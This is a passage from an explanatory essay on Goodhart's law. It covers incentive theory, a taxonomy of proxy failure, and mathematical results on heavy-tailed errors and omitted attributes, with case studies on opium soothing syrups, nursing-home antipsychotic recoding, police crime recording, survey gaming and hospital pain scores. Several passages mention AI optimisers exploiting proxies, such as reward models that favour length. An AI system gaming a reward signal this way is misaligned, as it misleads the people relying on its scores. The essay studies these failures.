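where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour of the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the time the employee takes from the second for every hour she adds to the first. Suppose an hour of cleaning is worth 10, an hour of company is worth 15, and each added hour of cleaning displaces 0.4 hours of company. The bonus should be 10 − 6 = 4. If cleaning displaces company hour for hour, the formula gives −5, and the home should penalise cleaning. But some tasks help each other, as when a carer chats while she makes the bed. Then d is negative and the bonus should exceed 10.

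Some business practices fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that American electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains usually gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason not to neglect it.

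The carer who stops talking to residents has neglected part of her job, but the rooms really are clean. The complaints manager does something worse, because suppressing complaints makes the figure itself misleading. Holmstrom and Milgrom say in a footnote that the employer should weigh the effort wasted on such manipulation against the real work that the bonus encourages. If the manager can suppress complaints without limit, a fixed wage would remove the reason to do so, but the owner would have to rely on the manager's goodwill for the repairs.

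### Four ways for a score and a goal to come apart

A proxy can also fail without any employee trying to earn a bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The mildest distortion comes from selection alone. A ministry surveys a thousand towns and picks the ten happiest as models for the rest. Those ten are probably happier than average, but they were probably also lucky in who answered the survey, so a second survey would place most of them lower. This regressional effect occurs with every imperfect measure.

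An extremal effect occurs when an optimiser goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal. Suppose that among people who sleep between five and eight hours, those who sleep longer are happier. An optimiser that extended this trend would prescribe twenty hours of sleep, because it treats a rough summary of ordinary lives as a law. In other cases, the summary is exactly right for ordinary conditions, but different causes take over outside them. Smiles may be a good sign of happiness until somebody looks for the widest and most constant smiles, which could come from a drug. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between estimating within the data and extrapolating beyond it. Extremal effects are harder to foresee than regressional ones because the link between proxy and goal changes suddenly.

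Causal effects arise when someone acts on a sign instead of just reading it. Contented shop assistants smile more, so a shop orders all its assistants to smile. The smiles then depend on the order and no longer show who is contented. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a program that learns to predict the quality of answers may give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

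The last mechanism, called adversarial, involves other people with their own aims. A charity that funds the courses with the happiest graduates gives course providers a reason to admit only cheerful applicants. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the reward itself creates the problem, after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A clinic that earns a fee for every patient whose mood score improves can raise its income by recording low moods at the first visit.

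The complaints manager produces a cobra effect because the owner's bonus leads her to suppress complaints. If the owner had lengthened the complaint form herself to collect more information, then taken the fall in complaints as good news, the effect would be causal. Customers would be equally annoyed in both cases, but changing the manager's pay would help only in the first.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional effect doesn't sound like what Goodhart was describing. The second objection is weaker than it first seems, because selection alone can destroy nearly all the value of a proxy if the errors are of the wrong kind. The objection seems persuasive because Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse, and a town that turns out slightly less happy than it looked doesn't fit that description.

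### How much of a higher score is real?

The proxy is the true value plus an error: M = G + ξ. An official chooses among many programmes by their measured effect on happiness. Their true effects, G, follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors, ξ, follow an identical curve and are independent of the true effects. Because the two have the same distribution, a programme that scores 4 has, on average, a true effect of 2 and an error of 2. On average, half of any gain in the score is real, however high the score.

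If the two curves have different widths, the real share is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the scores. A better survey, with a quarter of the error variance, would raise the share from one half to four fifths. With either survey, the official should choose the highest score and expect some disappointment.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors that depend on the true value. If the true values have variance *a*, the errors have variance *b* and the covariance between them is *c*, then when *a* is larger than *b*, the share of a very high score that reflects true value approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is always positive. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero, so the score is little use for ranking them, but their average true value keeps rising.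 The paper calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

If the errors vary more than the true values, the share can be negative, but only when *c* is below −*a*. Higher scores would then tend to go with lower true values among ordinary programmes too, and a pilot study could reveal this. With bell curves, a proxy that works in ordinary cases also works in extreme ones.

Errors can also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. For example, most programmes might have small errors while one in a thousand frightens respondents into giving top marks. In a simple heavy-tailed case, the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. One error in a hundred is then above 10, and one in ten thousand is above 100. The true effects follow the same bell curve as before.

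| Programmes the official keeps | Average true effect, bell-curve errors | Average true effect, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by score | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the official does best by keeping roughly the top fifth of programmes, whose average true effect is about 0.85. Keeping fewer lowers that average. A programme that scores 100 nearly always has an error of about 100. One with an excellent true effect of 3 needs an error of 97 to reach that score, while one with no effect needs an error of 100, but errors above 97 are only 6% more common than errors above 100. Excellent programmes are therefore hardly more common among the top scorers than among all programmes.

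*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed, in a slightly stricter sense than usual, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the official raises the minimum score, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options. If the error instead has a tail thinner than any exponential curve, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass grows without limit.

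El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied goals that have a maximum, as a happiness scale does. If the measure's errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the average true value of the selected options first rises as selection on the score gets stricter, then falls back to where it started. Among the top scorers, score and true value can even become negatively correlated, because power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. An option with a low true value needs a larger error to reach the top group, so if it gets there, it tends to score higher than a better option.

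El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply to a particular family of errors, but they show that a high correlation is not enough to make strong selection safe.

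If a measure's errors are independent of the true value, the worst outcome in the limit is that selecting for high scores achieves nothing. Selection can leave things worse than they started only if the largest errors occur where the true value is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, so ordinary checks would not reveal a problem. But extreme errors are most likely where the true value is lowest, and as the required score rises, the average true value falls without limit. Wellbeing measures could plausibly have this feature, since a contented person can seem only slightly happier than they are, whereas a heavily sedated one might seem perfectly calm.

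Majka and El-Mhamdi found a second case, in which very large errors coincide with very low values of the goal. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the average true value to a quarter, and the average approaches the lowest possible level as the required score keeps rising. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, contrary to the pattern for independent errors.

Such a dependence can also arise because people respond to the optimiser. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the service has already shown them. They scored 100,000 versions of the service using an estimate of the user's satisfaction that understated how strongly the user's tastes would drift. Across all versions, estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest estimate, 61,099, produced actual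 satisfaction of only 986, while the best available version would have produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the simulation compelling evidence about real services because it is so simple.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising a proxy will start to do harm. Predicting this would require knowing how likely very large errors are, and therefore the true value of extreme options, but anyone who knew that would not need a proxy. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems and conclude that there should be a limit on how hard developers optimise them.

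Their argument about the breaking point is stronger than their claim about the default, which relies on the expectation that errors can grow in the many directions a proxy leaves unmeasured. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but their reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, which they doubt.

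### What the measure leaves out

So far, the measure has been the goal plus an error. In the care home, the measure covers one part of the goal and ignores another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to the ignored part when resources are limited.

In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they cannot all increase without limit, and each has a lowest possible level. An optimiser receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and it eventually raises the proxy as far as possible.

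The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser, even with no hostility towards that attribute, could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed one. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

People might care little about what they lose, so this isn't necessarily a disaster. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, if the benefit of each attribute relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The example assumes that benefits and resource use simply add up across attributes, and that each further unit of an attribute always uses at least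 some fixed amount of resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of overall value, optimising the proxy will then end at or below that level if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. The theorem applies to every proxy that leaves something out, whatever method the optimiser uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website whose value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The website starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and with diversity and wellbeing at 7, for a total of 16. Its designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they optimise only those. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But revenue and engagement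 can still increase, so the optimisation continues until they are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. The loss could be much greater if wellbeing could fall far below zero and if pushing it down freed more resources.

This explains why harm can result even if nobody has misread anything. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* contrasts the theorem with the results on independent errors, where the optimiser achieves nothing for the goal in the limit but does not do unlimited damage. An independent error does not reduce what people value, whereas under the theorem every gain in the proxy eventually takes resources from something they value.

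A proxy that lists everything that matters can still go wrong if it also rewards a means as though it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal that brings a large reward, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a financial adviser scored mainly on how much clients enjoy their retirement, but also slightly on their savings, might keep them saving until they died.

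### When chasing the score does no harm

The strictest guarantee limits a measure's error for every available action. Suppose a happiness score is never wrong by more than 0.3 points, whichever policy a government chooses. The policy with the highest score is then at most 0.6 points worse than the best policy, because the best policy scores at most 0.3 below its true value, and the chosen policy scores at least as high and at most 0.3 above its own true value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the proof and warns that a small error on tested cases does not provide the same guarantee, since an optimiser may find actions that nobody tested.

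Without such a limit, a proxy can still be safe if its errors are thin-tailed and independent of the goal, or if the goal has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in the second case the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest scores. When a few programmes do enormous good and no error is nearly as large, a very high score probably belongs to one of those programmes. A measure can also safely leave out anything the optimiser cannot affect.

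The complaints bonus is safe for a different reason when the manager can put no more than 6 units into suppression. The measure is as flawed as before, but the manager cannot suppress complaints enough for the flaw to matter. If the owner tried the bonus in a hundred offices with managers like this, complaints and grievances would fall together in every one. She would have good evidence for the scheme, yet it would fail with a manager who could put 7 units into suppression.

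## What happened when a quiet child was taken for a contented one?

A baby can complain only by crying. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, carers could buy cheap syrups that stopped the crying, usually because they contained opium or morphine. The syrups quietened babies who were teething, hungry or ill with a bowel infection, and once asleep, they all looked as if nothing was wrong.

### What the bottles contained

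Godfrey's Cordial, the most popular brand in Britain, was mainly treacle and laudanum, which is opium dissolved in alcohol. *Overdosing with Opium, a Serious Pediatric Problem in England* (1981) puts its strength at 1¼ grains of opium an ounce, or about 80 milligrams. Dalby's Carminative, a remedy for wind and colic, also contained laudanum. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, an American product of the 1840s that sold around the world, contained morphine. The San Francisco doctor W. F. M’Nutt, in *Mrs. Winslow’s Soothing Syrup* (1872), cited an analysis that found nearly a grain of morphine and related drugs in each ounce. He reckoned that a teaspoonful was as strong as about 20 drops of laudanum, and that no doctor would dare give a six-month-old more than three drops. The label's dose for that age was a teaspoonful three or four times a day, equivalent to 60 to 80 drops a day.

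Opium acts more strongly and less predictably on infants than on adults, as Beck explained in *On the Effects of Opium on the Infant Subject* (1844). Small doses also build tolerance. M'Nutt treated a five-month-old who had swallowed six teaspoonfuls of Mrs. Winslow's syrup in under two days. He thought the child had survived only because of earlier, smaller doses. A mother who had given one baby the syrup for months without harm had therefore learned little about what it would do to her next.

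The directions added to the danger. Mrs. Winslow's label told parents to keep giving the syrup until the child was "free from pain", which they could not observe. In 1889 a Quebec coroner blamed six deaths on another syrup, whose directions, according to *Death in Soothing Syrup*, called for a teaspoonful every hour until the child became quiet. Under that rule, the babies in the worst pain are likely to get the most opium, because they take the longest to quiet.

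*Notes on a Case of Poisoning from Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup* (Hirsh, 1885) describes a boy of twenty months with colic whose mother gave him half a teaspoonful at a time, as the directions said. He dozed after two doses, but at three in the morning the pain made him whine again. She gave him a third dose at five and a fourth 45 minutes later. At breakfast he sat in his high chair with his head hanging and recognised nobody. Hirsh revived him, but was sure the boy would have died without treatment.

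### Why the quiet was misleading

Opium could stop a baby's crying without removing its cause. In *Nursery Government in Its Sanitary Aspects* (1857), Barker described how bad food or stale air made a baby ill and fretful, the mother drugged it to relieve its distress, and the drug made the illness worse. *Poisoning Children* (1885) complained that children were silenced with narcotics while their stomachs might still be full of indigestible food.

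Sedation was particularly dangerous for a hungry baby, who would neither cry for food nor readily take it. M'Nutt's patient did not nurse for several days. North Marston History's *The Fatal Effect of Godfrey's Cordial* (2021) reproduces a report of the inquest on Thomas Walker, aged eleven weeks, whose mother had given him Godfrey's and a brew of poppy heads to stop him crying. He became emaciated, and one morning she found him dead beside her. The witnesses agreed that his parents had otherwise treated him very kindly. The Victorian Web, citing an investigation for the Privy Council, concludes that opium killed more infants by starvation than by overdose.

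Quiet could also keep parents from seeking help. Finch (1999), in *Soothing Syrups and Teething Powders*, studied inquests in the Australian colony of Queensland. In one from 1888, farmers far from the nearest town had given their newborn daughter Chlorodyne, a mixture of chloroform and morphine, for what seemed to be severe stomach pain. Her mother told the coroner it had worked so well that she saw no need to send for a doctor.

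### Who chose the drug

The person who chose and paid for the baby's syrup was also the one who enjoyed the quiet. As early as 1718, the apothecary John Quincy complained of nurses who gave children opiates "more for their own Ease than anything else" (quoted in Hudson, *The poor child's nurse*).

An 1846 review of the *Second Report of the Commissioners*, an official inquiry into large towns, summarises what the chemist Lyon Playfair learned from druggists in Lancashire. One in Manchester estimated that five out of six families in his district regularly gave their children narcotics. Another, in Rochdale, was disgusted by the suggestion that the habit was widespread there, and put the figure at no more than six in ten working families. People who found Godfrey's Cordial too expensive boiled solid opium at home with sugar, treacle and spices. These are shopkeepers' estimates for poor districts,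 so they are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

The druggists also described small children who recognised the bottle, reached for it and bit the cork. Like the users of Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, the children may have wanted the next dose because of the previous ones. An observer who judged the syrup by what the children seemed to want would still have counted their eagerness in its favour.

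Many mothers had to return to the mill soon after giving birth, leaving the baby with a neighbour, an old woman or a girl. Witnesses told parliamentary inquiries that these minders dosed babies to keep them from being troublesome. Crane (1989), in *The Image and the Realities of Opium Use*, thinks such accounts owed a good deal to middle-class prejudice. She gathered the memories of seventy elderly working-class people, doctors and pharmacists in Lancashire and Cheshire, and none of her interviewees had been looked after by a childminder. They mostly remembered exhausted mothers in crowded houses. One woman recalled that her mother put a few drops of laudanum in a baby's milk because the father worked nights and the neighbours knocked on the wall.

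Crane's witnesses were recalling the early twentieth century, so their accounts are not evidence of how minders behaved in the 1840s. But they show that the problem did not depend on callous carers, since a loving mother also had to decide how much to treat crying as a problem for the baby and how much as a problem for everyone else.

Manufacturers aimed their advertisements at the buyer. Morris recounts in *Opium* that advertisements for Mrs. Winslow's promised a "natural, quiet sleep" from which the child would wake "as bright as a button". Other advertisements called it "perfectly harmless" and showed happy families. Druggists sold an unbranded mixture called "quietness". Hudson reproduces a satirical print in which a woman learns that her house is about to collapse with her child in the loft. She is not worried, because she gave the child a bottle of Infant's Preservative before going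 out.

When the syrup quieted a baby, the buyer came back for another bottle. Customers might have stopped buying it if they had connected it with babies' deaths, but even coroners found that connection hard to make.

### What the death figures can show

*The British Journals* (1840) summarises coroners' returns for England and Wales in 1837 and 1838. About 50 of the 543 deaths that juries attributed to poison were of children whose mothers or nurses had given them too much opium, laudanum, Godfrey's or a similar preparation. The true number was certainly higher, since some coroners sent no return and the list covers only deaths that an inquest attributed to poison. The verdict on Thomas Walker, for instance, was "Natural death", although the newspaper that reported it called him a victim of Godfrey's. A baby that starved under sedation was even less likely to be counted as poisoned.

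Other figures for deaths from opiates are probably too high, because parents gave the drugs to babies who were already ill, often with diarrhoea. Finch attributes between a quarter and a half of infant deaths in the late nineteenth century to diarrhoea, and many babies who died after taking a syrup would have died without it. In the Queensland inquests of the 1880s and 1890s, about one sick infant in six had been given a ready-made medicine at home, but juries often failed to ask about medicines and parents had reason to conceal them. Even complete answers would not have shown how many of those children died from the medicine.

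The Registrar General counted 13,362 more child deaths in Manchester over seven years than he considered natural. He listed opium among the causes, along with filthy houses, impure streets and long days without a mother's care, but the total does not show how many deaths each caused.

Crane reports that recorded infant deaths from opiate poisoning fell from 46 in 1868 to 6 in 1896, while overall infant mortality stayed at around 153 per 1,000 births. If opiate use really fell that steeply, opiates cannot have been a leading cause of infant death unless something else got worse at the same time. But Crane's interviews suggest that many families kept using them, so the decline may partly reflect changes in how doctors and coroners recorded deaths. In 1907 the London pharmacologist William Murrell said that soothing syrups and similar preparations killed 15,000 children a year, a number that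 Finch describes as much quoted and misquoted. Nobody had enough evidence to determine the true number of deaths, which could have been anywhere between 6 and 15,000.

### What the syrups had in their favour

Opium relieves pain and slows the bowel, so it was one of the few treatments that visibly helped a baby with diarrhoea. According to Finch, most doctors accepted that soothing medicines could be effective when used carefully. As late as 1900, a senior surgeon in New South Wales recommended that every household with infants keep a bottle of Chlorodyne. Clean water and safe milk would have prevented more of the illness, but a mother in a Lancashire terrace could not supply them herself. For a child in severe pain, an opiate might have been the kindest treatment available.

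That defence covers a measured dose for a known complaint, but not nightly doses for a hungry baby or a label recommending several times what a doctor would risk. It also assumes that the buyer knew what she was giving. *Lethal lullabies*, a history of the practice, describes opium's danger to infants as common knowledge, yet the mother who brought her baby to M'Nutt did not know that soothing syrup contained morphine. A parent who knew that opium could kill a baby could therefore still give it unknowingly.

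Mothers did not reliably learn from experience that these remedies could do harm. Ellen Kenna, whose infant son died in Queensland in 1888, had given her children the same opium-based remedy for twenty years while raising eleven. Another mother who had lost a baby after using Mrs. Winslow's told the coroner that the syrup "did not do it any good", but didn't seem to suspect that it might have done harm.

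### Labels, exposure and restriction

Britain's Pharmacy Act of 1868 required sellers to label opium as poison, but it exempted patent medicines, the branded remedies with secret recipes. Until then, the makers of Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup had disclosed "a small amount of morphine" on the label. Finch found that they deleted those words after the Act but did not change the recipe until courts began to convict unqualified people for selling the syrup.

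The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 took the opposite approach. It required labels to state the quantity of any morphine, opium, alcohol and certain other drugs, and it prohibited false statements about the contents. Manufacturers could still put opiates in medicines for babies, and shops could still sell them without a prescription. Doctors' organisations provided some of the publicity that the law did not. In 1909 the British Medical Association published the formulas of popular remedies in *Secret Remedies*, and in 1911 the American Medical Association listed Mrs. Winslow's under the heading "Baby Killers".

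Historians disagree about when the makers removed the morphine. Finch says the 1890s, whereas Hudson gives 1909 for Britain and 1915 for the United States. If Hudson is right, the American change came nine years after the labelling law, but in the same year that the Harrison Act, a federal law restricting the sale of narcotics, took effect. The timing suggests that restricting sales got the morphine removed when labelling had not. A label helps parents who would refuse the drug if they knew about it, but it does less for a baby whose carer knows and wants a night's sleep.

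Home remedies can fall outside both kinds of law. Akram, Fazil and Ullah (2021), in *Poppy Intoxication in Infants and Children*, recorded 32 cases of poppy poisoning at one Pakistani hospital between January 2019 and January 2020.

### Quiet residents in American nursing homes

People with advanced dementia may also be unable to explain what is wrong. A resident who shouts or hits out may be in pain, frightened or lonely, and is also hard work for the staff. Antipsychotics, drugs developed for illnesses such as schizophrenia, can subdue this behaviour. They can also relieve real distress, but the US Food and Drug Administration has warned since 2005 that they raise the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. Federal law forbids nursing homes to use drugs as restraints for the convenience of staff. But an inspector reading a chart can't easily tell whether a drug relieved a resident's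 distress or only stopped the shouting.

In July 2012, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that oversees these homes, therefore began to publish the share of each home's long-stay residents who were taking antipsychotics. It later included this figure in the homes' star ratings. As Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use*, the measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette syndrome, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. The exclusion is medically sensible, but it lets homes improve the figure without changing anyone's treatment.

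Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics and none has an excluded diagnosis. The published rate is 20%. If the home records schizophrenia for eight of the 20, the rate falls to 12 out of 92, or 13%, although all 20 still take the same drugs.

Nationally, the published rate fell from about 24% in late 2011 to below 15% by 2019. In 2021 the health department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of long-stay residents whom homes had recorded as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no Medicare claim for treating it. In 2022 the inspector general found that the number of residents with such unsupported diagnoses rose 194% between 2015 and 2019. These residents were concentrated in relatively few homes, and in 99 homes they made up at least a fifth of all residents.

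A diagnosis may be true even without a matching claim, since an old illness may have needed no separate treatment that year. But schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, so a cluster of new cases among people in their eighties needs explaining. Homes also sometimes failed to report antipsychotics, according to *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, which compared homes' own assessments of residents with Medicare records of prescriptions and diagnoses.

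Recoding cannot explain the whole decline, because many residents did stop taking antipsychotics. Some of them may have received other drugs instead. The inspector general found that the share of long-stay residents on some psychiatric or other mind-altering medicine stayed at about 80% from 2011 to 2019. As antipsychotic use fell, the use of anticonvulsants rose. These are epilepsy drugs, some of which also sedate, and the published measure did not count them.

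In January 2023 the Medicare agency announced audits of schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes. It would cut a home's quality-measure rating to one star for six months if it found a pattern of inaccurate coding. In 2025 it announced that it would calculate the antipsychotic measure from insurance claims as well as from the homes' own assessments. This makes the figure harder to manipulate, because a home cannot remove a pharmacy's claim by changing its own records. But claims show only which drugs residents received. Somebody still has to check whether a quiet resident is in pain, hungry or afraid, and the staff best placed to do so often benefit when residents are quiet.

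## What happens when people are paid for fewer complaints or happier survey answers?

Unlike many nursing-home residents with dementia, most customers, patients and citizens can say what is wrong. An organisation that wants better figures therefore has to do something about what they say. The complaints manager, whose figures were invented for illustration, did this by lengthening a form. The evidence from real organisations consists of a few well-investigated cases and many unchecked stories.

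### Reports that disappear from the count

The Sapphire unit in the London borough of Southwark investigated rape and other sexual offences. The Metropolitan Police judged such units partly by their detection rate, the share of recorded crimes that officers solved, and in 2008 Southwark's was poor. The unit adopted a procedure that encouraged officers to take retraction statements from women whose cases seemed unlikely to reach court. Officers could then record "no crime", which removed the case from the detection rate. If a unit solves 10 of 100 recorded rapes, its rate is 10%. If officers then persuade 30 women with unsolved cases to retract, the rate rises to 10 of 70, or 14%.

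The Independent Police Complaints Commission concluded in 2013 that the procedure had raised the detection rate and that the unit had adopted it under pressure to meet targets. In one case the unit dropped, the man a woman had accused later killed his two children. The evidence is unusually good because the procedure was the unit's policy, so investigators did not have to infer motives from the figures.

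It is harder to say how common this is. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces failed to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them. The inspectors blamed targets, but also poor supervision and weak knowledge of the rules, so the estimate does not show how much targets contributed.

### The long walk in Houston

Complaints can also fall without anyone hiding them. Alex Stone's *Why Waiting Is Torture* (The New York Times, 2012) describes a Houston airport where passengers complained about the wait for their luggage. Managers hired more baggage handlers and cut the average wait to eight minutes, but the complaints continued. Passengers walked for one minute from the gate and then stood at the carousel for seven. So the airport moved the arrival gates farther away and sent the bags to the most distant carousel. Passengers then walked six times as long,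 and complaints fell almost to zero.

If the bags still took eight minutes, a passenger with a checked suitcase walked for six minutes, stood for two and left no later than before. David Maister argued in a 1985 essay on queues that idle time feels longer than occupied time. If he was right, the walk made the wait less tedious, and it probably cost less than another shift of handlers.

But passengers with only hand luggage, who used to reach the carousels in one minute, now needed six and gained nothing in return. The walk was even harder for anyone with a bad knee or a tired toddler. Yet hardly anyone complained, perhaps because a long corridor looks like part of the building rather than somebody's decision. Passengers as a whole lost time. Whether they felt better on average depends on how many had suitcases and how much they minded walking, and the story gives only the number of complaints.

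### Asking for a ten

Staff can manipulate surveys in more ways than complaints, because somebody has to decide whom to ask, when and how. Grayson (2026), in *Gaming the Score*, describes employees who beg for a ten or say they will get into trouble without one. Others leave unhappy customers off the mailing list, offer discounts for high marks or fill in the form themselves. If a survey starts automatically at the end of a call, an employee may try to make an angry customer hang up first. Grayson works for Ipsos, a survey company that sells remedies for these problems, and gives no figures for how often they occur.

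Regulators and economists have better evidence for some of these practices. In 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case. The commission said that for about four years the company automatically published four- and five-star reviews while holding back hundreds of thousands of lower ones.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares two travel websites to look for fake reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. Hotels with a nearby competitor had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, especially if the competitor was a small independent business. This doesn't prove that any particular hotelier faked reviews, but if the two sites just attracted different kinds of guest, it is hard to see why the gap would depend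 on who owned the competitor.

Ratings can become less informative even when nobody cheats. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) examines an online market for freelance work where average ratings rose over the years by more than better work could explain. Clients knew that a mediocre rating could hurt a freelancer's chances of getting future jobs, so they hesitated to give one. As the average rose, an ordinary rating looked worse, which gave honest clients even more reason to hesitate.

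Paying for high ratings can also draw effort away from work that customers cannot judge, even when the ratings are honest. A driver notices at once whether a mechanic is friendly, but finds out much later whether he repaired the brakes properly. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) models an employee who divides effort between visible and hidden work, and does the hidden work out of concern for customers. A bonus for high ratings can then pull effort towards friendliness, much as a bonus for cleaning pulled the carer away from conversation.

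In the model, a garage can still benefit from asking customers for ratings. If its mechanics already repair brakes well, slightly more attentive service may be enough to make an adequate visit satisfying. Ratings can therefore be worth more to a business whose customers care most about hidden quality. Fay and Kozehgaran derived these results mathematically and did not observe any garages, so how often each effect is stronger in practice remains an open question.

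### Pain scores and opioids

Doctors have argued most about the case of American hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, surveys patients after they go home. Until the late 2010s, the survey asked how often their pain had been well controlled and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (CMS, 2017) recounts that the Medicare agency began publishing hospitals' pain scores in 2008 and using them to set payments in 2012. The country was then in an epidemic of opioid addiction, and many doctors feared that the easiest way to get a good score was to prescribe more opioids.

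This fear combines the claim that more opioids produce better scores with the claim that the payments led doctors to prescribe more. The payments could have increased prescribing even if the extra pills didn't make patients more satisfied, as long as doctors believed they would.

Hospitals had little money at stake in their pain scores. By 2017 the scheme affected 2% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Patients' experience made up a quarter of the total score, and pain about a tenth of that quarter. For a hospital that received $100 million, roughly $50,000 therefore depended on its pain scores. In a question session for hospitals published by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), a speaker called the effect on payment "negligible". But many hospitals had also linked the survey to bonuses for individual doctors or groups of doctors, as the Society of Hospital Medicine pointed out in *SHM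 Submits Comments to CMS on OPPS Proposed Rule*, so the survey could affect a doctor's pay even if it barely affected the hospital's payments.

The best-known study of whether opioids raise scores found no association. Lee and colleagues published it in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. It covered 31,481 surgical patients in 47 Michigan hospitals, according to NEJM Journal Watch. They divided the hospitals into five groups by the amount of opioids that patients obtained in the 30 days after leaving. According to AJMC, a journal of health-care management, 69.5% of patients in the group that prescribed least said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the group that prescribed most.

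All the patients had the same insurer. A bigger limitation is that the survey asked about pain during the hospital stay, but Lee and colleagues counted opioids patients obtained after discharge. A hospital that gave generous doses on the ward but few pills to take home would have counted as a low prescriber.

Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) did find a modest association between hospitals' rankings for pain control and new opioid claims, in 623,957 stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals. About 15% of stays were followed by a new opioid claim within a week of discharge, and the rate was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals at the 75th percentile for pain control than at those at the 25th. Of the stays with an early claim, 42.5% also had another claim more than 90 days after discharge. But the survey may not explain the association, because hospitals that take pain seriously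 may both relieve it better and use more opioids, whether or not they are surveyed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Linking Patient Satisfaction Scores to Physician Pay* (Berkovich, 2019) reports that, at practices in suburban Philadelphia, doctors who prescribed more narcotics, benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) and stimulants had higher satisfaction scores. Each extra percentage point in the rate of stimulant prescriptions went with a satisfaction score 0.66 points higher. Patients who want these drugs may look for doctors who supply them, which would produce the same pattern even if no doctor had ever changed a prescription to please anyone.

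A more direct test is to prescribe fewer opioids and see whether satisfaction scores change. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared patients who had keyhole hip surgery at one centre before and after it introduced a policy of prescribing less. Satisfaction did not change, but only 25 of the 113 patients had their operations after the policy began, so the study could easily have missed a moderate fall.

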